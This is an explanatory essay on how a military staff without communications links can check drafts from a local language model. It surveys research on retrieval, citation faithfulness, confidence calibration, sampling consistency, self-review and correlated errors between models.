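Scouts and drones give the freshest evidence about the enemy's position. Suppose the battalion has a drone with a range of 15 kilometres and a speed of 60 kilometres an hour. It can't reach the wood, but if it takes off at 0900, it can reach a point 15 kilometres up the road by 0915. If it finds the road empty all the way, any tanks coming that way need at least another 45 minutes at 20 kilometres an hour. The staff can then replace "two hours after setting off", which rests on a three-hour-old position, with "not before 1000 by this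 road", which is a narrower claim but much better supported.

The drone can miss tanks under trees or on another road. The jamming that cut the satellite link may also cut the drone's control signal, and its transmissions may reveal the crew's position. Observation also does little to check the figure of 31 tanks, because a crew that counts 12 knows only that there are at least 12, and a battalion with 31 on paper may have 19 running.

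Sensors are more useful for checking estimates of the unit's own forces, because friendly vehicles can report where they are. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) simulated a checkpoint guarded by drones and ground vehicles, which sent their positions and battery levels to a computer on site. A local model received those readings with the three most relevant rules from a stored list, then chose an action. If it sent a drone to the north gate, the system took a new reading to confirm that the drone had gone there. The smallest of the four models took 4.17 seconds to respond without a graphics card.

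The new position reading is independent evidence, but the comparison is less independent because the same language model made it under different instructions. A short ordinary program could compare two positions more dependably.

### Neighbouring units on a local network

A battalion that has lost contact with division may still be able to reach the battalion next to it. The neighbour's scouts may have seen the tanks in the model's estimate, or its engineers may know that a bridge on the route is down. A text message takes seconds to send, so most of the delay is the time someone needs to check.

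The Marine Corps is to evaluate software for such local networks from the company Ditto under Project Dynamis, its contribution to the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and forces across the services. Many networks pass all data through a server, so two devices in the same tent can't exchange anything once the server is out of reach. Ditto's software passes data directly between devices over whatever connections they have, including Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Eric Hanft, a senior vice president at Ditto and former Army infantry officer, told Defense One that ordinary phones can form such a network without new hardware.

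These are the seller's claims. Hanft said that Ditto had run experiments with American special operations units and Nordic forces, but Defense One reports no results from them. It also doesn't give a range or number of devices, or say what happens when jamming splits a network in two. It is not public whether any Dynamis test has cut the connection to the cloud. In 2024 the colonel then leading the project said that the wider joint network would not "come to fruition" without the cloud, so working without the cloud seems to be a recent addition to the project's aims.

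A local network can also make one report look like two. Suppose division sent the 0600 sighting to both battalions before the links failed. When the first battalion asks its neighbour about the wood, the neighbour finds the tanks marked there and confirms the position. The staff would then be more confident in the position without having any new evidence. To prevent this, every sighting on the network needs to carry the original observer's name and the time of the observation, and the staff should count reports with the same observer and time as one.

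Local networks break down too. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a simulated battle at Fort Irwin in which soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division carried tablets showing friendly forces, vehicles and buildings. Some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. A whiteboard map is a useful second record if somebody writes the time beside each mark and doesn't copy the marks from the model's draft.

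### What the people in the command post know

Staff members can make some checks without equipment. Anyone can check the arithmetic by dividing 40 by 20, and a tank officer can judge whether 20 kilometres an hour is realistic on that road after a night of rain. An intelligence officer who has studied this enemy for a year may remember that its tank battalions have grown.

The judgement about nightfall takes longer to check, perhaps half an hour of discussion. The staff can break it into smaller questions: when the sun sets, whether the enemy's tanks have good night sights, how this brigade attacked the last three times, and whether the bridge will carry a tank. Somebody may know each answer, or it may be in a stored document. If the last three attacks all came at dawn, the claim looks weaker.

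Officers' memories go out of date just as documents do, and two officers who agree may have learned the figure from the same manual. An officer who has just read "31 tanks" in the draft may also find the number familiar and mistake familiarity for knowledge. The intelligence section can avoid this by writing down its own figures before it opens the draft.

### How a stored library works

A disconnected laptop can still run retrieval, which searches a stored document collection and adds the passages found to the model's input before the model answers. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes one example, the Mission Assistant for Training and Evaluation (MATE), which answers pilots' questions from tactical manuals.

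The software first splits each document into segments. MATE uses segments of 1,200 characters, about 200 words, and repeats the last 250 characters of each segment at the start of the next. Without the overlap, a sentence on the boundary would be cut in two.

The next step is indexing. A small language model, separate from the one that writes the answers, converts each segment into a list of 384 numbers, and segments on similar subjects get similar lists. A 400-page manual with 3,000 characters a page would yield about 1,260 segments, whose numbers would fill roughly two megabytes. A laptop could store the index for a thousand such manuals in about two gigabytes.

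When somebody asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest segments. MATE scales every list of numbers to a length of one, then scores each segment by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the question and adding the products. With two numbers instead of 384, a question might be (0.8, 0.6) and two segments might be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28). The first segment scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.77 − 0.17 = 0.60, so the first ranks higher. MATE keeps the five best segments.

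This search can confuse two tank variants whose names differ by one letter, because the passages about them are alike. A keyword search handles exact names better. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran both kinds of search on a laptop and combined the two rankings.

Some systems then re-rank the top twenty or so segments with a second model, which reads the question together with each segment. This is slower than comparing lists of numbers but usually more accurate. Dantas describes no such step in MATE.

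Finally, the software gives the best segments and the question to the language model, which writes an answer. The answer can cite its sources because the software has recorded which document each segment came from. MATE passes on at most 4,000 characters, so only about three of its five segments arrive whole, and the model doesn't receive information that is only in the fifth.

### What three fighter pilots thought of MATE

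Dantas loaded one chapter of a published 1985 air combat manual, because he couldn't disclose classified ones, and wrote five questions about how fighters work in pairs. Three local models answered each question. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, who averaged 933 flight hours, rated all 15 answers from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.13, Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 4.00 and Mistral NeMo 12B averaged 4.40.

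The third question asked about the weaknesses of Fighting Wing, a formation in which a wingman follows the leader. Every pilot gave every model a 3. Dantas attributes this to retrieval, since changing the model made no difference. The pilots' general ratings support him. They gave their lowest mark, 3.67, to both the relevance of the retrieved passages and the use of those passages in the answers, and gave response time 5.00. But the pilots might also have disagreed with the manual on that question, which would produce the same pattern. The segments the search returned would probably show which explanation is right, but Dantas doesn't report them.

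He calls the results exploratory. In the evaluation, experienced pilots found most of the answers adequate when the right chapter was the only thing in the library. A battalion's library might hold hundreds of documents, several of which discuss tank battalions, so its search would be harder. The pilots also already knew the subject, while a tired watch officer may be asking because he doesn't know it.

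### Three checks on a citation

If the model writes that the enemy battalion has 31 tanks and cites page 42 of a stored handbook, the staff need to check that the passage exists, supports the claim, and is still true.

A program can make the first check. The model must copy word for word the sentence it relies on, and the program searches the handbook for an exact match. The search takes well under a second and catches invented quotations, but it will also reject some genuine ones if the handbook is a poor scan with misread characters.

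Somebody has to read the page to make the second check. Page 42 may give 31 tanks for a battalion in a tank brigade, while the opposing battalion belongs to an infantry brigade whose tank battalions have 40. The claim would then be wrong even though the quotation was exact. Reading a page or two takes a few minutes, so a staff can do it for the most important claims, but probably not for all twenty in a draft.

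The third check needs evidence newer than the handbook. If the enemy reorganised after the handbook came out, page 42 will not show it. The staff can only look at the handbook's date, judge how quickly such facts change, and ask a prisoner, a neighbouring unit or division when they can.

### How often cited passages fail to support the claim

Chaganti tested the second check on hardware like a unit's, a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory running a 4-billion-parameter model. He gave the model 63 research questions and a library of 1,062 scientific documents that contained the right sources for every question. The model wrote a short report for each question and cited its sources.

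When the model received 400 characters from each source, the cited source supported 45% of the cited claims. With 1,500 characters, support rose to 58%, and it was the same when the model was given the correct sources at that length instead of searching for them. When the model relied on its own search, its reports cited only about 40% of the right sources. More than half of the sentences in the reports had no citation.

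These figures are rough because another language model did the scoring, with no human readers, and the subject was machine learning research. Scores from a second model also showed that longer excerpts helped. Earlier work on large online systems is consistent with these results. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements. It also cites findings that readers consider an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not those citations support it.

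*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. A staff that finds no support for the 31 tanks on page 42 should therefore treat that count as unchecked and look for evidence elsewhere.

A model may cite badly because it answers from its training and attaches a passage afterwards. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took facts, mostly dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced them in the passages with false values, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from training.

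Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from training. The test included two of MATE's three models, and their rates were among the highest, at 13.3% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both still attached a citation to about nine in ten of their answers from training. The rate also depended on how far the document differed from the original. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

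In the 31-tank example, a staff may load a new handbook that gives 40, and the model may still write 31 and cite the new handbook. If the same pattern holds for tank numbers as for dates, which nobody has tested, a large reorganisation would be more likely to cause this error than a small one.

Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic checker, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, did no better than chance at telling answers taken from a cited passage apart from answers recalled from training. Qwen 2.5 7B gave 35 answers from training, and their values appeared nowhere in the cited passages because the researchers had removed them. The checker still gave those answers higher support scores on average than the answers that came from the passages.

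Searching the cited passage for the number itself would have flagged all 35 cited answers that didn't come from the passages. It would also have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of those that did. A unit can run the same search on any draft instantly. If a draft cites page 42 for the number 31 and "31" doesn't appear there, somebody should read the page. If it does appear, it may still refer to another type of battalion.

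Better checkers may come, but a staff should be careful with advertised catch rates. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a checker set to catch 90% of bad citations in easy examples caught only 37% of the harder ones that people had labelled.

### Victor, the Army's citing chatbot

The Army is building Victor, a chatbot that cites Army records. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, showed a prototype to WIRED in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, Victor combines a forum where soldiers answer each other's questions with a bot that writes a summary and cites the threads it used.

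By August the Army had identified for its Victor AI tool more than 1,600 databases of after-action reviews, professional papers, doctrine and training programmes, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). An official said at the time that the tool's release would begin in October. In September the general in charge told reporters he hoped to launch it before Christmas but was in no hurry, according to MeriTalk's *Army Eyes Pre-Christmas Launch for ‘Victor’ AI Tool* (2026).

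None of these accounts mentions using Victor offline, and neither does the Army's own description. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) calls Victor a "network engagement platform" and mobile application that connects existing systems. MeriTalk describes soldiers logging in from their own phones with an identity card and facial recognition. The Army may add a downloadable version, but the public evidence suggests that a unit that lost its link would probably lose Victor too.

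Victor may not contain the facts that a cut-off intelligence section needs most. IBTimes UK says it was trained on classified data from Ukraine and Iran, but MeriTalk says its initial users need access only to controlled unclassified information. A service on personal phones is unlikely to contain the latest classified assessment of an enemy battalion.

Victor's citations need the same three checks. A forum thread may exist and support the bot's answer exactly, but the soldier who wrote it may have been mistaken or describing a different front. Victor could still help before deployment if staff use it to find relevant documents and save dated copies of the originals.

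### Preparing the library before the link fails

A library for the river crossing would hold the enemy's organisation and equipment, planning factors for movement, road and bridge data, sunset and moonlight tables, and division's latest assessment with its reasons. It should also include the battalion's own strength and stocks, which the Army has worked on separately. DVIDS's *Coming soon*, an Army announcement from October 2024, describes a version of the Army's logistics system that downloads a unit's data, then synchronises at regular intervals, and can work without a connection for up to seven days.

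The staff should record the date on which each fact was true, because a handbook published in March may rest on information from the previous summer. They should also record the source and an expiry time. They can estimate how long a fact stays usable by dividing the largest error they can accept by the speed at which the fact changes. If they need to know the tanks' position to within 10 kilometres, and the tanks move at 20 kilometres an hour, a sighting expires after half an hour. The 0600 report would have expired at 0630, two and a half hours before the drone took off.

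The lives in this table are illustrations for the fictional battalion, and a real staff would set its own.

| Stored item | Date to record | Useful life | What to do after it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy organisation handbook | Date of the underlying information | One year, or until a new edition | Label the 31 tanks "paper strength" with the date |
| Sighting of the tanks in the wood | Time of observation | 30 minutes | Replace the point on the map with a circle that grows by 20 km every hour |
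| Bridge and road data | Date of last inspection | Until heavy rain or fighting nearby | Send scouts, or ask a neighbour |
| Division's view of the enemy's plan | Time of writing | One day, or until the enemy makes a major move | Keep as background, and have the staff argue the case again |

Every segment needs these labels, because splitting a handbook separates page 42 from the date on its cover, and a model that receives only page 42 gets no date. When the software builds the index, it can add a line such as "Enemy handbook, information as of June 2025, expires June 2026" to the start of each segment. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, should then compare the expiry time with the laptop's clock and print a warning beside any claim that cites an expired item.

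Staff should remove old editions from the search index when they add new ones. In the WARBENCH tests, contradictory facts did more damage than missing ones, and an index that holds both 31 and 40 gives the model contradictory figures. Staff can keep the old edition in a separate folder for human readers.

The staff should also test the library before the unit leaves, separately from the model's answers. They can write 50 questions, note the page that answers each one, and count how often that page is among the segments the model receives. If the model receives the right page for 30 of the 50, it has to answer the other 20 from its training or from the wrong page. Longer excerpts, a keyword search or a re-ranking step may raise the count. The staff should also print the most important pages, because a laptop can lose power during the same attack that cuts the link.

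## Can the model check its own work?

A cut-off staff may have time to look up only five of the twenty claims in a draft, and the local model can help them choose which five. Without a link, they can still ask the model how sure it is of each claim, ask it the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, have it review the draft, or give the draft to a second local model. These methods are fairly good at exposing guesses but poor at exposing a wrong fact that the model repeats every time, such as an outdated count of 31 tanks in an enemy battalion.

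Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method takes one extra request. The staff ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100, then look up the lowest-rated claims first. This helps only if wrong claims tend to get lower ratings than right ones. Calibration is a stricter standard that measures how closely the ratings match the share of claims that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it rates 90 are correct.

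Small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) ran eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a MacBook Air and asked each for an answer and a confidence score. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point to the wrong answer. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models looked better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to a confidence level that hardly changed.

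| Model | Science: accuracy | Science: AUROC of stated confidence | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.58 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.54 | 50.7% | 0.52 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.51 | 67.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence scores were almost no help in finding the other 11%.

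A staff can correct the model's confidence scores by testing it on questions with known answers. If the model marks every answer 95 and gets 70% right, they can read 95 as 70. But this only restates the error rate they already measured, and it doesn't show which claims are wrong. More generally, Shen proves that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking.

A weak ranking can still be useful. Shen used 200 known-answer questions from each set to look for a cut-off score above which no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B on the misconception questions, the cut-off kept 43.6% of the answers, and 14.2% of those were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all its answers. But only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified for a cut-off, and none did when Shen lowered the limit to 10%. When Shen applied five models' science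 cut-offs to the misconception questions, all five error rates exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A battalion that sets its cut-off using questions on American doctrine therefore shouldn't use it for questions on enemy organisation.

The overconfidence gets worse on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on difficult questions with up to ten options. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap was much smaller on easier tests. When the question's wording changed, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable number on three of the five tests.

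The evidence is better for gpt-oss-20b, which units are more likely to carry. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Brier scores, which measure the squared error in stated probabilities, so lower is better. On trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.12, while randomly guessed probabilities scored 0.26. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 scored 0.27, about the same as random guessing. A unit with gpt-oss-20b may therefore find the model's stated confidence useful, and can check by recording the scores during its hundred-question test.

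A model's internal values often hold better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple calculation on those values can recover a well-calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy, and that the values controlling its stated confidence are almost unrelated to that estimate. Anyone can read the internal values of an open-weight model, and a small program trained on them (a probe) scored about 0.10 to 0.12 on the same trivia questions for all three models. A battalion staff couldn't build a probe in the field, but they could ask the supplier for one before buying.

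### Asking the same question ten times

A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. If it has learned a fact firmly, the answers will mostly agree. If it is guessing, they will scatter. Semantic entropy measures the scatter in meaning, so that "31 tanks" and "the battalion has thirty-one tanks" count as the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the steps:

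1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialised program makes this comparison.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p, and add up −p × ln p over the groups.

Suppose the intelligence officer asks the model ten times how many tanks the enemy battalion has. If all ten answers are 31, the only share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If seven answers are 31, two are 40 and one is 30, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The officer should look up the claims with the highest entropy first.

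Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and got an average AUROC of 0.79. That is well above what Shen measured for stated confidence, although the models and questions were different. Farquhar's team also adapted the method to longer text by splitting biographies into single claims, having a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to those questions. A staff could check the paragraphs of an estimate the same way.

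Semantic entropy only detects guesses, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this limit on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separating errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

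Comparing a model's repeated answers can miss most of its errors, because the model may make the same error each time. For *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three cloud models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on seven tests. Depending on the test, all the samples had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of the cases where the model was wrong, so the entropy was zero. The 99% came from synthetic financial texts full of easily confused names, which are worryingly similar to a file of unit designations. The probabilities the model assigned to each word still gave some warning in many of these cases, and a local model's software can record them. But on every test, at least a fifth of the repeated errors looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

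For the claim about 31 tanks, ten identical answers show that the model has learned the figure firmly, but not whether the figure is current. Sampling is even less useful for the claim about the wood, because the model copies the position from the 0600 report and will do so however old the report is. It is more useful for the judgement about nightfall. If six answers have the enemy waiting for dark and four have it attacking at once, the staff learn that the reports they supplied don't settle the matter. They learn much less if all ten agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed fifty samples per question from several models. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a graduate-level multiple-choice question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

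Planners who need a rough quantity, such as the fuel a brigade burns in a day, gain little by asking a model thirty times and averaging the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 estimation questions with 15 open-weight models, 11 of them below 15 billion parameters. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, but the answers to each question clustered around the same wrong value. Every model also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

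### What ten answers cost on a laptop

The time a check takes depends mainly on how long each answer is. At the speeds EdgeRunner AI measured for gpt-oss-20b, a full answer with reasoning takes nearly two minutes on a light laptop. Ten answers to one question would take nearly twenty minutes, and ten answers for each of twenty claims would take more than six hours.

Short answers take much less time. Shen's models took between 0.14 and 2.55 seconds to give an answer letter and a confidence score. At the slowest rate, two hundred such answers would take eight and a half minutes. The staff can get closer to that time by asking for a single number or place name and setting the reasoning to low, though answers without much reasoning may be less accurate. An ordinary program can also group short answers, which saves the extra model runs that compare meanings.

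Sampling uses power, which is limited when the command post runs on batteries. Suppose the laptop draws 40 watts while running the model and has a 70-watt-hour battery. Both figures are assumptions, and a unit should measure its own. Six hours of sampling would use 240 watt-hours, more than three full batteries, while eight and a half minutes would use less than 6 watt-hours. A staff that can't recharge should therefore sample only the claims that could change the commander's decision.

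### Asking the model to review its draft

In a self-review, the staff give the model its own draft and the reports behind it, ask for a list of errors, and then ask for a corrected version. The result depends on how they present the draft. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that average, a model that fixed 80 of 100 errors in a user's text would fix about 28 of the same errors in its own.

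Pasting the draft into a new session as somebody else's text helps only a little with real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The planted errors were easier to catch because many were simple slips that the model knew how to fix. A model that has learned the wrong strength for a tank battalion will not flag 31 in anyone's draft. Tsui tested models without a separate reasoning stage, and links their failure to correct themselves to training data that contain almost no examples of self-correction. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-20b may do better, because the training data Tsui examined for such models contain many such examples.

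Self-review works best when the draft can be tested against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, the review removed an average of 66% of the errors. On reasoning and knowledge questions the gains were smaller, and the review sometimes made results worse. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Most of the models were much too large to run on a laptop, so a local model would probably gain less.

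A staff could ask the model whether a draft estimate assigns more companies than the battalion has or puts a unit in two places at once. The staff should ask for a list of possible errors and make any changes themselves, because an automatic rewrite can replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

### Asking a second model to review it

The staff can instead load a model from another developer, give it the draft without the earlier conversation, and ask for the same list of doubts. Two models of 20 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, need about 20 gigabytes together, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory would have to load them one at a time.

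*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by a different one. The test used 30 items (software, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come more from the second model's ability than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

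That last result is the most relevant to a cut-off unit, since its second model will be lightweight too. The best combination in Song's test still missed more than four errors in ten. Song's paper has a single author and covers software and teaching material, and all the reviewers ran in data centres. Nobody seems to have published the same test with two laptop-sized models and a staff estimate.

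Tan and colleagues got a small gain from a small second model by training a probe on its internal values as it processed the first model's answer. For repeated errors by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. This method also needs a supplier to build the probe beforehand.

A model reviewing a draft is weakest at spotting what the draft leaves out. In tests on flawed chains of reasoning, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models flagged contradictions in 100% of cases and fabrications in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. In a comparison of prompts, the detection rate for omissions ranged from 31% with a general request to 79% with a list of error types, and both prompts wrongly flagged one sound chain in five. So the staff should ask directly what is missing, for example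 a second road to the crossing, and expect some false alarms. They also shouldn't expect the model to catch 95.6% of the false facts in an estimate, because a false grid reference, for example, may contradict nothing else in the draft.

### Why two models make the same mistake

A staff can also put the same question to both models and treat agreement as confirmation, but agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while chance would give 33%. For 349 open models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or the same base design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

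Later work found similar results. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and still found that different models' errors on the same estimation question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

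Tan and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time. But Llama3.1-70B is five times larger, so it could probably answer many of the questions correctly. It also doesn't fit on a laptop.

Suppose two local models are each wrong on 25% of questions, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 25% of the questions that the first gets wrong. Suppose that correlated errors raise this to 60%. The table compares the two cases over 400 questions.

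| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 225 | 260 |
| Only one model right, so they disagree | 150 | 80 |
| Both models wrong, with the same answer | 25 | 60 |
| Times the models agree | 250 | 320 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 10% | 19% |

Agreement between the models cuts the chance of error from 25% to 10% if their errors are independent, but only to 19% if their errors are correlated. Models with correlated errors also agree more often, so the staff would feel more reassured. Disagreement would expose 75 of the first model's 100 errors if the errors are independent and 40 if they are correlated.

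Assuming that both models always give the same wrong answer is the worst case. If they matched on only 60% of the questions that both got wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' four-option test, 12% of the agreements would be wrong in the correlated case. The worst case is realistic for an outdated fact, because both models probably learned the old figure from the same manuals.

The choice of second model therefore matters. EdgeRunner 20B is a further-trained version of gpt-oss-20b, so using one to confirm the other is close to asking the same model twice. Google's Gemma 4 comes from another developer, so it would be a better choice, though its errors will still overlap with theirs.

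### Circular reporting

Intelligence officers call a similar problem circular reporting. One source's report passes through several people and comes back looking like confirmation from someone else. For example, a neighbouring battalion may confirm the tanks in the wood from the same 0600 sighting. Two models that learned the figure 31 from the same old handbook likewise seem to confirm each other.

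In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten models judging other models' answers had an average correlation of 0.21. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. This gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, so the ten judges provided roughly as much information as three or four independent ones.

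Tracing human reports to their original observers shows whether they came from the same source. Nobody can do that with a figure from a model's memory, because it comes without an observer or a date. Retrieval solves part of this problem by giving the staff sources to compare. If two models cite page 42 of the same handbook, the staff have only one source.

A staff can also mistake the model's own estimate for independent confirmation. Suppose the battalion copies the model's figure of 31 into its running estimate, the neighbouring battalion copies it from there, and somebody adds the neighbour's estimate to the stored library. The next day the model may report 31 again, with a citation to the other unit. To prevent this, the staff should keep every figure from a model marked as such until somebody has checked it against outside evidence, and keep model-drafted text out of the search index.

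## Does an explanation help a reader who has nothing to compare it with?

An explanation is a model's own account of the reasons for its answer. A local model can write one for every claim in a draft without a communications link, so a cut-off staff may find explanations the easiest remaining way to judge the draft. In experiments with civilian readers, explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answers, even wrong ones. Explanations helped readers catch errors mainly when they contained something the reader could test on the spot, such as a sum, a contradiction or a statement about something in view. At the river crossing, the reasons for the two-hour estimate are therefore worth reading closely, but the reasons for the figure of 31 tanks are of little use.

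### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong answer from it. Researchers long hoped that explanations would reduce over-reliance, because a reader who sees bad reasons should reject the answer, but most experiments found no such effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute this to effort. A reader can accept the model's answer with almost no work, or can engage with the problem by solving it alone or checking the model's solution. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes engaging much easier. In many earlier experiments, checking the reasons took about as much effort as answering the question, so people had little incentive to do it.

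Five experiments tested this with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a computer's suggestion to help them. In most of the experiments, the suggestion was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were right on their own. Some participants also saw the computer's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

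The drawn path reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 grids), which are slow to solve alone, but made no measurable difference in small and medium ones (10 by 10 and 25 by 25). When the computer listed the steps of the same path in words (left, up, right), people over-relied as much as those who got no explanation. An extra group of 15 people saw the path turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

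Models usually explain their estimates in words, which did not help in the mazes. A better explanation of the two-hour estimate might be the model's assumed route, drawn on a stored map. If the route crosses a river where the map shows no bridge, an officer will see the error at a glance, whereas finding it in a paragraph of road numbers could take several minutes.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, a reader can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighting the phrases that led a model to classify a film review as favourable is not enough to verify the classification, because those phrases may be praise from a review that ends in disappointment.

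Fok and Weld sorted 29 published experiments by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In the five where they did, people working with the model outperformed both the people alone and the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the model's answer with a confidence score and no explanation also worked. Because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were published, the pattern is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance for several of the maze experiments, so those experiments are better evidence, though for a narrower claim.

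On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the model's stated reasons produced its answer. A model might reach "two hours" by imitating a similar sentence in its training text and add the division afterwards, but the staff can still redo the division.

It matters whether the reader has the means to check the model's estimate. Fok and Weld borrow a list of conditions from research on how one member of a group convinces the others of a right answer. The members need a shared system of reasoning, enough information to settle the question, and enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution. The member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A cut-off staff may meet every condition except having enough information to settle the question.

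A patient person can always check a path through a maze, because all the evidence is in the maze. Staff who have lost communications can't check a model's claim that there are tanks in a wood 40 kilometres away. If the model explains that a drone crew reported the tanks there at 0600, it has given a good reason, but the staff no longer receive the feed that would confirm it. They can't work out the position alone either, so they can only accept the claim or leave it open.

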